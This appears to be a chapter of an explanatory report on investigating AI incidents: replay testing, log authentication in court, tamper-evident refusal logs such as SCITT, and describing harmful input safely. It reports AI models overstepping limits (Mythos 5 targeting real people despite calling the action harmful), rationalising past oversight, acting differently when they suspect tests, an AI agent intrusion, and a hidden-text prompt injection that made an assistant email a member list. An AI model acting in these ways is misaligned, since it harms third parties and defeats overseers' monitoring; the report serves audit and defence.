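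After about four corrective edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the action would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it took the action in every run they observed, even with all 16 edits. It did so much less often, in 3 of 25 runs, when they added a section to the summary that explicitly forbade the action. With so few runs, the true rate with this section could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

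This is good evidence against the simple explanation, but much weaker evidence for any particular alternative. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model tends to favour justifications that let it finish the task. All 15 kinds of justification that they identified as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. For example, the model found a settings file for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the project's owner was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. But the researchers had no access to details of how Anthropic trained the model, and they describe their evidence about the underlying cause as indirect.

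Investigators should treat a model's logged reasoning as evidence of what the model wrote, but be more cautious about using it to explain why the model acted. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports the institute's caution that written reasoning is not enough to show exactly what drove a model. Written reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. After a separate incident, Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the reasoning made the actions look justified.

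Asking the model afterwards isn't much more reliable. Six of the seven models in these replays frequently went ahead in conditions where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models. An investigator questioning a model after an incident could therefore get a different impression depending on the question.

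The starting point of a replay also affects the result. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of some kind in 9 of the 43 original test runs (21%). Anthropic then ran its own replays from a particular point in the transcript. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, the model took the key action in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The two figures for Mythos 5 are compatible because replays that begin late in a transcript measure how often a model takes the action after reaching that point, and most fresh runs may never reach it.

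A model may also notice that it is in a replay. The institute left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these results because the model too often suspected that its environment was simulated. In a second experiment with 100 new scenarios, it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never went ahead in the replays, but the researchers think this may be partly because it suspected that they were testing its conduct. If the stand-in mail tool looked fake, the library's assistant might behave unusually well, and staff could wrongly conclude that the white line was harmless.

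### From a success message to a loss

A replay cannot show what happened outside the system. The library's mail software returned a success message, which normally means only that it accepted the email for sending. The recipient's server could still have rejected the email a minute later, and the library's mail server should have a log of whether it did. After that, only the recipient knows whether anybody opened the attachment, unless the members' details turn up for sale or in a fraud.

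The OALABS logs contain much more, but they have a similar limit. They document the breach of at least 14 companies. For each successful break-in, Claude drafted a report on how the attacker had got in and what the data might be worth in dollars. Help Net Security notes that nothing in the logs confirmed that he had sold any data or stolen any money. An investigator who added up Claude's estimates would therefore be reporting losses that may never have happened. The companies presumably had to pay for the clean-up, but the evidence for those costs would be in their own accounts.

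### The account holder and the person typing

File dates in the OALABS case showed that the Claude installation had been in use for months before the attacker had it. He had copied it instead of installing it himself. When the researchers put the sessions in order, they found that the early ones belonged to a software developer who used Claude on a rented server to design websites and work on other harmless projects. The attacker broke into that server on 2 February 2026 and on 16 February copied all of it to a host he controlled. He used Claude for the break-in, so the session logs include that too.

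OALABS Research found that the developer and the attacker had both used the same installation. Anyone who assumed that one installation meant one user would probably have attributed the breaches to the developer, a web designer. Only the dates, the hosts and the abrupt change in the work distinguished the two people. The attacker's directory also contained archives of other stolen Claude installations, so he had probably done this before. Criminals also steal API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software to a provider. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a political hacker who used stolen keys.

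Investigators can no longer reliably tell two users apart by their skill. The OALABS attacker typed vague requests such as "recon this" and left Claude to find the weaknesses and write the code. The resulting commands looked like the work of someone far more capable than he seems to have been. In the September report, Anthropic concludes more generally that an operation's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it.

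The researchers believe the attacker is a young man in Addis Ababa. He asked Claude to help edit a résumé that contained his full name, education and LinkedIn profile. Later, while checking whether somebody had broken into one of his machines, he confirmed his home network address to the agent. They also had other evidence consistent with this.

Separate mistakes on different days that point to the same person are much stronger evidence than an account name, but they aren't proof. Someone working on a résumé may be helping a friend with it. The same folder had also held months of earlier work by somebody who had nothing to do with the crimes. Before accusing anyone, the police would want the internet provider's records for that address and, ideally, the computer itself.

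Investigators will probably see more evidence of this kind. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* explains that tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave prompt logs on the machines that run them, and Talos researchers have collected many of these logs. In some cases there may be no human operator. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed an intrusion by an AI agent without knowing who was behind it. Huang's (2026) *MAESTRO Analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic Agent Hacking Incidents* notes that OpenAI confirmed five days later that its own models had done it during a test.

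### A legitimate user who looked like an attacker

In the OALABS case, an innocent person's installation contained a criminal's work. *Codex Red*, Huntress' two-part report on an investigation from March and April 2026, describes a user whose own work looked criminal but was innocent.

A user was building two web applications on a Linux computer with help from Codex. On 19 March, the user complained that the computer's fans were very loud. Codex suggested slowing the processor, the fans went quiet, and the user said the problem was resolved. But somebody had hidden a cryptocurrency-mining program on the computer, and it kept running. Anyone relying on the chat log alone would have recorded a success.

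A few hours later, the user installed monitoring software from Huntress, a security company, and it began raising alerts. Some of the commands behind the alerts came from intruders and others came from Codex, including one that checked whether the user's own application was responding. Codex had packed several operations into one line and suppressed the error messages, which is how attackers often write commands. An intruder looking for services to attack might have run nearly the same check.

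The analysts separated the user's activity from the intruders' by reading Codex's session logs and chat history and matching the times. Huntress calls this work necessary but slow. The prompts showed somebody setting up projects, developing applications and later asking for security checks. In the OALABS case, respectable-sounding prompts accompanied criminal commands, so investigators who have only the prompts or only the commands can easily blame or clear the wrong person.

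The absence of a log entry proves something only if the log is complete. The intruders deleted more than 40 log files on 6 April, and the monitoring software was installed after they had arrived, so the analysts couldn't tell how they had first got in. On 16 April somebody reinfected the rebuilt machine, and this time Huntress could observe the activity, which was consistent with an attack on a known flaw in software that one of the user's applications relied on. Huntress sells monitoring and makes a case for buying it in the report, but it also states plainly what its evidence couldn't show.

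### Machine records in court

A court that receives a log has to decide whether it is authentic, whether hearsay rules exclude it, and how far to trust the system that produced it. The Federal Rules of Evidence govern these questions in U.S. federal courts, and many states have similar rules.

Rule 901 requires the party that offers an item to produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party claims. This is a low bar, because the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the item authentic. The jury then decides whether it is. One accepted way to authenticate computer output is to describe the system and show that it produces an accurate result. An engineer could explain to the court how the library's software writes its records, when the software last failed, and who can change the records.

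Since December 2017, a qualified person has often been able to authenticate an electronic record in writing. Rule 902(13) accepts a certificate for a record that an electronic system generated, if the certificate shows that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, and the expert usually certifies that the copy's hash matches the original's. The other side must receive reasonable notice and a fair chance to challenge the evidence. The certificate establishes only that the record is authentic, so the other side can still object that the record is hearsay or irrelevant.

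Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts. Under the federal rules, only a person can make a statement, so appeals courts have generally held that data a machine produces by itself, such as a time stamp, is not hearsay. The reviewer's note in the library's record can be hearsay because a person wrote it. The library could try to have the note admitted under the exception for business records, which requires that somebody with knowledge made it near the time of the event, as a regular practice of the organisation. A note from a weekly review of flagged requests is more likely to qualify than a library's first such note, written after it had called a lawyer.

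A different rule applies to a user's prompts. If the library sued the member, it could offer the member's own prompts as evidence against them without facing a hearsay objection. But it would first need evidence that the member typed them, and the OALABS case shows why an account name may not be enough.

A classifier's score raises a harder problem, because it is closer to an expert's opinion than to a time stamp. In August 2025, the federal judiciary's rules committee published a proposed Rule 707 for public comment. The rule would apply the standards for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if the same evidence from a human witness would have to meet them. The party offering the evidence would have to show that it is more likely than not the product of reliable methods applied reliably to sufficient data. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments.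 On the usual timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027.

The British Post Office convictions show why computer records need evidence that the system producing them was working properly. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, in cases that relied on figures from an accounting system called Horizon. Faults in the system made money appear to be missing. For most of that time, English criminal courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't, and the defendants had no access to the records that might have provided that evidence.

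The library could probably get its record admitted in a US court with two certificates and a matching hash. The member could then accept every entry as accurate, including the upload from their own account, and still say they never saw the white line.

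## Showing that a log is complete and unaltered

The certificates and matching hash that might get the library's record into court would prove that the copy matches the file the expert copied, but not that nobody had edited that file beforehand. The library runs the software, controls the storage and would look bad if the email came out, so an insurer or regulator could reasonably ask how anyone would know if staff had altered the log.

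Somebody may have changed a log entry after the software wrote it. An entry may be missing because somebody deleted it or the software never wrote it. An entry may also be unaltered but false, for example if the software recorded a refusal when the user got an answer. Cryptography is very good at exposing changes, but it exposes only some missing entries and hardly any false ones.

### Hashes and hash chains

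A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns "Hello World!" into a 64-character value that starts with 7f83b165. Without the exclamation mark, the value starts with a591a6d4, and the rest is also very different. Nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 value, or to recover an input from its value except by guessing inputs and hashing them.

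If the library gives its insurer the hash of a record on the day of the incident, the insurer can hash the record again a year later and detect any edit. Doing this separately for every record would be tedious. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so the latest value covers the whole log. Here is a chain of three entries, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Entry | Contents | Hash of the previous entry | Own hash |
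|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:11, PDF received | none | 8c1e |
| 2 | 14:02:19, email tool called | 8c1e | f07a |
| 3 | 14:02:31, summary sent | f07a | 52b9 |

If someone rewrites entry 2 to say that no tool ran, its hash no longer matches the old hash, f07a, stored in entry 3. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain. But the library could rewrite entry 2 and then recompute every later hash, which takes a computer seconds. It could also delete entry 3 without breaking the chain, because no later entry refers to it. Neither change would be detected unless someone outside the library already held the value 52b9.

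### Signatures and append-only logs

A digital signature ties a statement to whoever holds a secret key. The library could sign the statement "The assistant called the email tool at 14:02:19 on 14 October", and anyone with the matching public key could check that the library's key had signed those exact words. If the library later denied the call, the insurer could produce the signed statement if it had a copy. But a signature doesn't prevent the library from deleting a statement it never shared.

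An append-only log makes such deletions detectable. In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a general design for these logs known as SCITT. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes how it works. An issuer, here the library, signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which another organisation can run. The service checks the signature, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt proving that it was added. Similar logs already record the certificates that identify websites.

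The service can arrange the hashes as a tree. It hashes each statement, hashes those values together in pairs, and keeps pairing the results until one value, the root, is left. The root depends on every statement in the log. Birkholz and colleagues' sample receipt, from a log of eight statements, needs only three other hashes to recompute the root. Doubling the log adds one hash, so a receipt from a log of a million statements needs about 20. A related proof shows that today's log begins with everything in yesterday's, in the same order.

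A dishonest service might show the insurer one log and the regulator another. The insurer and regulator could detect this by comparing the roots they were given. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) also recommends regularly publishing the root somewhere that neither the operator nor the service controls, such as a public blockchain or a time-stamping service.

Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that registering a statement proves only that the issuer produced it, not that it is true. They also acknowledge that an issuer can register some statements and withhold others.

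### The Grok images

*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes using these logs to record what an AI system refuses to produce. An incident involving Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, prompted the proposal.

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in real photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. In a *New York Times* investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and estimate that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaign group, estimated that there were just over three million sexualised images of men, women and children, including more than 23,000 of children.

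The two estimates count different things. The newspaper ran two AI models over 525,000 images, checked some by hand and counted only images of women. The Center took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and included people in swimwear. Its figure for children is based on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that the Center didn't look at the prompts, so its total includes both altered photographs of real people and invented images. Neither estimate covers what people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

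According to Kamimura, the provider said its moderation was working while this went on, and outsiders couldn't check. The public record largely supports that. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) quotes a mid-January statement by Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, that Grok "will refuse to produce anything illegal". When X announced new restrictions, the British regulator Ofcom (2026) welcomed them, but could report them only as X's own statement.

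Regulators have some means of checking. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the regulator has used its formal powers to gather extensive information, though as of October it had not reached a finding. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced another investigation in January and said that the risks "seem to have materialised". That case was still undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) called it a critical test of the law.

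Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns Grok's maker, in November over Grok's safeguards. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States*, the company says automated classifiers screen prompts and review outputs. Virginia alleges that the moderation is inconsistent and that users can get around it. The public cannot tell how many requests the classifiers have stopped.

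### Four events and two rules

In Kamimura's draft, the AI system signs a short statement for each event and registers it with a transparency service. There are four types of event:

- ATTEMPT means that the system received a request. It contains a hash of the prompt and the type of input, and can include the session, the model, the policy and a hash that stands for the user.
- DENY means that the system refused. It can include a risk category, a score, a reason and whether a human reviewer was involved.
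- GENERATE means that the system produced the content. It can include a hash of the output.
- ERROR means that the system failed for a reason other than policy.

The software must create the ATTEMPT before any safety check begins, and every ATTEMPT must have exactly one outcome, either DENY, GENERATE or ERROR. If logging began after the check, an operator could log the requests that its filter handled well and skip the rest. Once an ATTEMPT is registered, a missing outcome leaves a gap that an auditor can see. In version 04, from October 2026, Kamimura claims only that this rule makes selective logging detectable among registered attempts, which is more accurate than the previous version's claim that it "prevents" selective logging.

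This works better the sooner the operator registers its events. Kamimura suggests registering them daily for a basic deployment, within minutes for a regulated one and within seconds for the strictest. An operator that registers once a day can look over the day's results before sending anything. The time stamps also come from the operator's own clock, so the auditor can't confirm that an ATTEMPT came before the safety check.

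The draft has no field for a risk category on a GENERATE event. In Grok's case, the log could have shown that Grok generated 4.4 million images and how many requests it refused, but somebody would still have had to look at the images to find out which were sexualised.

It would be even less useful for the library's PDF, because the assistant produced a summary and the log would contain one ATTEMPT and one GENERATE, with no sign of the email. Kamimura limits the draft to content generation and refers readers concerned with agents to a separate proposal. That proposal, *Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026), describes a signed record of a test that deliberately attacks an agent system. The record contains the system's exact grounds for refusing each attack and all the events the attempt produced.

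### Testing the count

Suppose an image service registers 10,000 attempts in a day. It generates 9,400 images, refuses 580 requests and has 20 errors:

$$10{,}000 = 9{,}400 + 580 + 20$$

The sum alone is a weak check, because it would still balance if one attempt had two outcomes and another had none. Kamimura therefore also requires each outcome to name its attempt, and an auditor should match them one by one. Even that misses several ways of cheating:

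| What the operator does | Attempts | Generated | Denied | Errors | Does it balance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs honestly | 10,000 | 9,400 | 580 | 20 | Yes |
| Deletes 50 GENERATE events | 10,000 | 9,350 | 580 | 20 | No |
| Deletes 50 attempts with their GENERATE events | 9,950 | 9,350 | 580 | 20 | Yes |
| Registers 50 generated images as refusals | 10,000 | 9,350 | 630 | 20 | Yes |
| Never logs another 50 requests | 10,000 | 9,400 | 580 | 20 | Yes |

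If an operator deletes attempts together with their outcomes, every remaining attempt still has a matching outcome. The refusal rate rises from 5.80% to 5.83%, which nobody would notice. To detect the deletion, the auditor needs a commitment to the whole set, which is a value fixed in advance that depends on every entry. The root of an append-only log is one example. Kamimura also mentions a batch whose published commitment includes the number of events. If the operator committed to 20,000 events at midnight (10,000 attempts and their outcomes), an auditor who received 19,900 in March would know that 100 were missing. The commitment would not reveal events deleted before midnight, because it would cover only the remaining 19,900.

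A false refusal is harder to expose, because the DENY is properly signed and refers to a real attempt. Someone with one of the 50 images could show that the system generated it, but would also need evidence linking the image to that attempt.

The count leaves out requests that the system never logged. Kamimura says so and suggests attestation, in which a computer gives signed evidence of the software it is running, but warns that even this doesn't establish that every request reached the log. An operator could run a second copy of the model on a machine that keeps no log.

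Evidence from outside the log can help reveal missing entries. The library rents its model, so it could compare its log with the usage on its provider's bill, but a company that runs its own model has no such bill. An auditor could also send requests from ordinary-looking accounts and look for their hashes in the log. By the same arithmetic as for replays, 300 test requests would have about a 95% chance of exposing an operator that left out 1% of requests at random.

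An operator trying to hide something would probably leave out the worst images rather than a random selection, and an auditor may not be able to request those images lawfully.

### A log without the prompt

Kamimura requires a hash of each prompt and forbids storing the original. This keeps the audit log from becoming a collection of harmful material. It also keeps private messages out of a log designed to prevent deletion. Storing them there would be hard to reconcile with the right to erasure under European privacy law.

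The drawback is that nobody can recheck the operator's judgement from the log. Suppose the system refuses the novelist's scene about a poisoned rival and registers a DENY with the category "terrorist content" and a score of 0.94. An auditor can confirm that the operator registered this statement and hasn't altered it since, but can't tell from the message's 64-character hash whether the category fit the scene. The novelist could settle the question by producing the original message, if she had kept it exactly as sent.

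The log also doesn't show how similar two prompts are, because even a tiny change to a prompt produces an unrelated hash. If an attacker sends 300 slight variations of one jailbreak, the log will contain 300 unrelated hashes. The session identifier or the user's hash might connect them, but both are optional in the draft, and an attacker can change accounts.

Taken literally, "The original prompt MUST NOT be stored" is stricter than it needs to be, because it would stop the operator from keeping even a restricted copy. Kamimura's broader framework suggests a more practical approach for sensitive data, in which the operator registers only the hash and keeps the data in a separate system where it can be deleted. An auditor with permission could then read the prompt, hash it and confirm that the hash matches the one in the log. After the operator deleted the prompt, the log would still show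 that the event had happened.

### Guessing what was hashed

A hash hides its input only if the input is hard to guess. The inputs behind the sample ATTEMPT in Kamimura's draft are easy to guess. The prompt hash begins 7f83b165, like the hash of "Hello World!" above. The image hash matches the hash of the word "test", and the user hash matches that of an empty input. These placeholders are harmless, but anyone could identify a real prompt the same way, by hashing a list of likely prompts and looking for matches.

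User identifiers are often easier to guess than prompts. If the library hashed its five-digit member numbers, a laptop could hash all 100,000 possibilities in under a second and identify every member in the log.

Kamimura recognises this risk for prompts and recommends access controls, rate limits on queries and limited retention. Access controls and rate limits don't help once somebody has a copy of the log, and limited retention is hard to apply to a log that nobody is supposed to delete from.

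A keyed hash is a better defence. HMAC-SHA-256, a standard method, mixes a secret key into the calculation, so someone who has a list of likely prompts but not the key can't compute the values to compare. The same prompt still gives the same value under the same key, so the operator can recognise exact repeats. The operator has to guard the key, because anyone who gets it can test guesses against the logged values.

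A keyed hash also makes outside checks harder, because the auditor who sends test requests and the novelist can no longer find their requests in the log without the operator's help. The operator could use a different random key for each record and reveal a record's key when somebody needs to check it, but it could then no longer spot repeated prompts from the log alone.

### A draft among several

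Kamimura's proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that the IETF has not adopted or endorsed. It will expire in April 2027 unless Kamimura renews it. It lists no known implementations from outside Kamimura's organisation, which has published a proof of concept but has not assessed it against the draft. According to the draft, no regulator, court or auditor has accepted such a package of events as evidence. The underlying SCITT design has stronger standing because it is an IETF standards-track document.

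European law doesn't create an immediate need for it either. Kamimura's framework, published in July, gives 2 August 2026 as the date the AI Act's logging duties become enforceable, but the Digital Omnibus has postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest. The framework also lists tamper-evident storage as a requirement of Article 12, but the article doesn't mention it.

Several other drafts from 2026 describe ways to record what agents do. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) links log entries in a hash chain but makes signatures optional, so an operator that kept the only copy could still rewrite the chain. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) gives the log to an independent custodian and requires an unbroken sequence of records. A gap in the sequence would reveal a deleted attempt even if its outcome were also missing, unless the operator could renumber the remaining records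 before sending them. That version of the draft expired in October. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) combines SCITT with attestation, which gives an auditor some evidence about the system that produced the records.

*Verifiable ACRs* (2026) defines a signed record of the whole conversation, including messages, tool calls and the model's reasoning, which is almost the opposite of hash-only logging. With this record of the library's incident, an auditor could read the white line, see the email call that followed and decide whether the reviewer had classified the attack correctly. Anyone else who obtained the record could do the same, and could also copy the line into another PDF.

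## Describing harmful input without repeating it

Most people who have to respond to the attack on the library don't need to see the white line. A description is enough for the director to decide whether to tell the members, and for the engineer on call to decide which tool to switch off. It also keeps a reusable attack out of their inboxes.

A safe-language description is a neutral account of an adversarial input that supports a decision without reproducing usable harmful content. "Safe-language framing" is not an established term for writing one. The nearest established literature is about research papers. *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022) advises researchers in natural language processing and calls the safe discussion of harmful text an unresolved issue. It classifies harms by type, by whether the researchers were looking for harmful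 text or found it by accident, and by whom the harms affect, including the people who handle the text. It also proposes HARMCHECK, a standard for documenting how a study handled such text. A log is more demanding in one respect, because somebody may have to act on the description within minutes.

### Masking, euphemism and deletion

Masking replaces personal details, such as names and email addresses, with placeholders. It protects the people mentioned in a prompt but does not remove the attack. If a filter masked the outside address in the library's PDF, the instruction would still work with any other address.

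A safe-language description names the harm plainly, because a euphemism hides how serious the input is. An on-call engineer who reads "inappropriate content" in a log can't tell whether the user typed a swear word or requested sexual images of a child. The name of a harm may be unpleasant to read, but it rarely gives anyone the means to cause that harm.

An operator that has to delete a payload should describe it first, if the law allows anyone to look at it, because nobody can describe it accurately afterward.

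### How much each reader needs

The working rule is to include what the reader needs to decide, and leave out what would help someone repeat the attack or obtain the harmful result. Different readers make different decisions, so one version won't serve them all. Four levels of detail cover most cases:

| Level | In the library's case | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Full payload | The unaltered PDF | An investigator replaying the attack, or a developer retraining the classifier |
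| Redacted text | The wording of page three, with labels in place of the instruction's key phrases | A reviewer checking the category |
| Structured description | Channel, technique, objective, harm, outcome and severity, with a few sentences of explanation | The engineer on call and the director |
| Statistics | One successful indirect injection in October | The library's board and the public |

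Many jailbreaks work through the structure of the message, such as the invented scenario and the order of the requests. Redacting the dangerous nouns can leave that structure intact, so redacted text belongs under access rules close to those for the unredacted payload.

Statistics are the safest level of description, but a count of one still describes a single event. In a small town, a published count of one attack "through a member's upload" might let people guess which member it was.

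### Choosing the words

A description should start with the text and mention its author later, if at all. A colleague can check the statement "The file contains a hidden instruction," but "A malicious user uploaded a file" adds a claim about the user's character that nothing in the record supports. A busy reader may act on that claim and suspend the account before reading further.

Reviewers should label every inference as an inference, preferably in the same words each time. If they always write "apparent aim", a later reader can find all the inferences and set them aside when new evidence arrives.

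A writer who names the technique and the harm category, and cites the scheme they come from, doesn't have to explain them. A reader who doesn't know what "hidden text" means can look up the scheme's general definition instead of learning it from a live example.

A labeled placeholder should replace the harmful request. The label should give the category, as in "[Request for instructions to make an explosive]", because "[restricted request]" could stand for almost anything. But an adversarial input often also contains wording that gets the request past the safeguards, and the placeholder doesn't hide that wording. The examples that Lu published for HiddenLayer's taxonomy show the wording in full, with a placeholder where the request would go.

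Anthropic gave three outside research groups descriptions of how people use Claude. According to its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the company shared most descriptions of what misusers had attempted but redacted those showing how they got around its safeguards. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards hold up over several turns of conversation, names the kinds of framing that worked, such as an academic or simulated setting, but withholds the exact prompts.

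These choices suit each publisher's readers. HiddenLayer's readers build detectors and need to know what an attack looks like, while Anthropic's readers study what people want from a chatbot. But someone who collected both kinds of publication could combine a request from one with the wording from the other. An operator should decide separately whether to repeat the request and whether to repeat the wording, and consider what is already public about each.

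The description also needs the outcome and a severity rating, with the reason for the rating. The one-line summary in the library's record mentions that hidden text directed the assistant to email the member list, but not whether the assistant did so. Anybody who read only that line might assume that the assistant had refused. A rating of "High" isn't enough on its own, because nobody can tell later whether the reviewer was worried about the data or just cautious.

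A description should never quote operational detail, such as quantities, ingredients, code, the order of steps or the exact words of an instruction. Almost nobody's decision depends on whether a recipe called for 5 grams or 50. A chemist who does need the quantity to judge whether the recipe would work should read the restricted copy. The same rule applies to the model's answer, which may be more dangerous than the prompt if the model complied.

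### Three summaries of the library's attack

The first attempt repeats the payload. The brackets stand for words that the real summary would contain:

> Page 3 of the PDF contains this instruction in white type: "[the whole instruction, word for word, including the outside address]". The assistant followed it.

This is accurate, and an investigator would find it useful. But it would spread a working attack, and the director still has to work out from the attacker's prose what the library lost. The next version goes too far the other way:

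> A user attempted a prompt injection through a document. Staff are aware of the issue.

Nobody could misuse this, but nobody could act on it either. It accuses the member, and "attempted" suggests that the attack failed. The director wouldn't learn that the member list was involved. A usable version is longer than either:

> An uploaded PDF contained an instruction, in white type on a white background, for the assistant to email the member list to an outside address (indirect prompt injection, hidden text; ATLAS 2026). The apparent aim was to obtain the list. The assistant complied, and at 14:02 UTC on 14 October 2026 the mail software accepted an email with the list attached (3,412 rows). Delivery is unconfirmed. Severity is high because the list contains personal data. The member who uploaded the file asked only for a summary, and the record does not show whether they knew about the instruction.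 The full text is in RC-2, which is restricted.

With this description, the engineer can suspend the email tool and the director can start preparing a letter to the members. The description omits the instruction's wording and the address, but an attacker who read it would still learn that hidden text works on this assistant and that the assistant can open the member list. The library should therefore keep even this version internal until it has fixed both problems.

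### When the topic is the dangerous part

Suppose a user asks the library's assistant how to produce a dangerous biological agent, and the assistant refuses. The reviewer could write: "Request for production instructions for a hazardous biological agent. No evasion technique. Refused. Severity: high, because of the possible harm." Someone reading this entry could decide that a specialist should look at the original today.

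The specialist will want to know which agent the input involved. Naming a notorious one adds little to what newspapers have already published. But if the user's idea is unusual, such as a harmful use for an ordinary product that few people associate with weapons, naming the product and the use could pass on the only part that was hard to think of. This could happen even if the description contains no quantities or steps and follows all the wording rules above.

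*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper separates data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where a general idea is dangerous even without the details. The idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb was an idea hazard because a capable developer could work out the rest. Leaving out operational detail when describing harmful input deals with data hazards but does little about idea hazards.

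Bostrom also describes attention hazards, which can arise even when the information is public. Someone who wants to do harm has to search through many possible methods for a good one, so pointing at a promising method shortens the search. A log can do this by accident. For example, a monthly table might divide dangerous requests into 30 topics and give the share that the assistant answered, which is zero for 28 of them and 10% for the other two. Even though the table contains no prompts and no secret topics, an attacker who saw it would know which two topics to try.

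Withholding the topic of a harmful input can draw attention to it. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment may conclude that the idea is valuable. *ADVERSA* withholds the descriptions of two of its test objectives but identifies both by code, so readers can see exactly what is missing. It offers summaries to verified safety researchers on request. This is honest and probably right for a research paper, but in a log that forty people read, an entry marked "topic withheld" would attract the most interest.

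A log can avoid this by giving every request in the area the same broad label, such as HiddenLayer's "high-risk scientific assistance", and keeping the specific topics with the restricted copies. The unusual request then looks like the ordinary ones. But staff can't judge its urgency from the label, so whoever sets the severity must have read the original.

Bostrom's definition covers only true information, and a user's theory about a weapon may well be wrong. The library's reviewer has no safe way to check the theory and should treat it as if it were correct. Bostrom also doesn't weigh the harms of disclosure against its benefits, so his categories can help an operator notice a risk but not decide whether to withhold information.

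Bostrom uses "evocation hazard" for the risk that a vivid account will set off psychological reactions that a dry account of the same event wouldn't. This is a good reason to describe self-harm or abuse in flat prose, even where the text contains nothing anyone could copy.

### Summaries written by machines

The libraries' classifier produced 10,940 flags a year, too many for anyone to write a careful paragraph about each. AI companies have used models to summarise conversations since at least 2024, when *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) described Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude.

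In Clio, a model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. The model is instructed to leave out private information. Software groups similar answers, and a model writes a title and short description for each group. The system drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes descriptions that still contain private details. Analysts see the groups, not the conversations. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the correct broad topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. It cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

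Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts all asking for search-engine keywords on one topic, although no single conversation broke the rules. It also showed that the company's safety classifiers had wrongly flagged people seeking help with their CVs and players discussing monsters' combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons.

For safety investigations, though, Anthropic switched off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and let a few authorised staff trace results to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio isn't useful for finding rare events; the library's single PDF, for example, would never have formed a group. They add that the model may invent details or miss sarcasm, and that Clio can't establish what a user intended.

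*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a system that Anthropic presented in February 2025 for reviewing individual users' activity. A model first reduces each exchange, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, to a structured summary of a few hundred. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report that cites particular exchanges. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which nobody had listed among the harms to look for.

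Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the summaries of single exchanges with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the exchange was harmful. These are good figures, but they come from the company that built the system and apply to one type of use. If the libraries had the same accuracy, about 440 of their 10,940 flags would come with a misleading summary. Anthropic also put the summaries under the same access rules as the conversations. An accurate machine-written summary can still be full of usable detail, so accuracy alone doesn't make it a safe-language description.

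Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, use summaries only to find suspicious behaviour and leave the judgement to a person. Their tool summarises each action an AI agent takes, removes details specific to the task, and shows which kinds of action are unusually common in one group of agents. The reviewer can click on any action to read the original. In one test, 79 of 4,006 actions by a coding agent involved looking through a project's history, where the agent could find the answer it was supposed to write. In the tool's suggested reading order, the first confirmed case came third on average. Without the summaries it came about 31st, no better than in a random order. The summaries helped less in the two other tests, moving the first case from 8th to 4th and from 3rd to 1st.

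The original actions still matter, because a model may give only a harmless-sounding description of them. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of these history searches, it described the search as routine. It recognised the problem only after they gave it a report explaining the trick.

### What went wrong with Clio's successor

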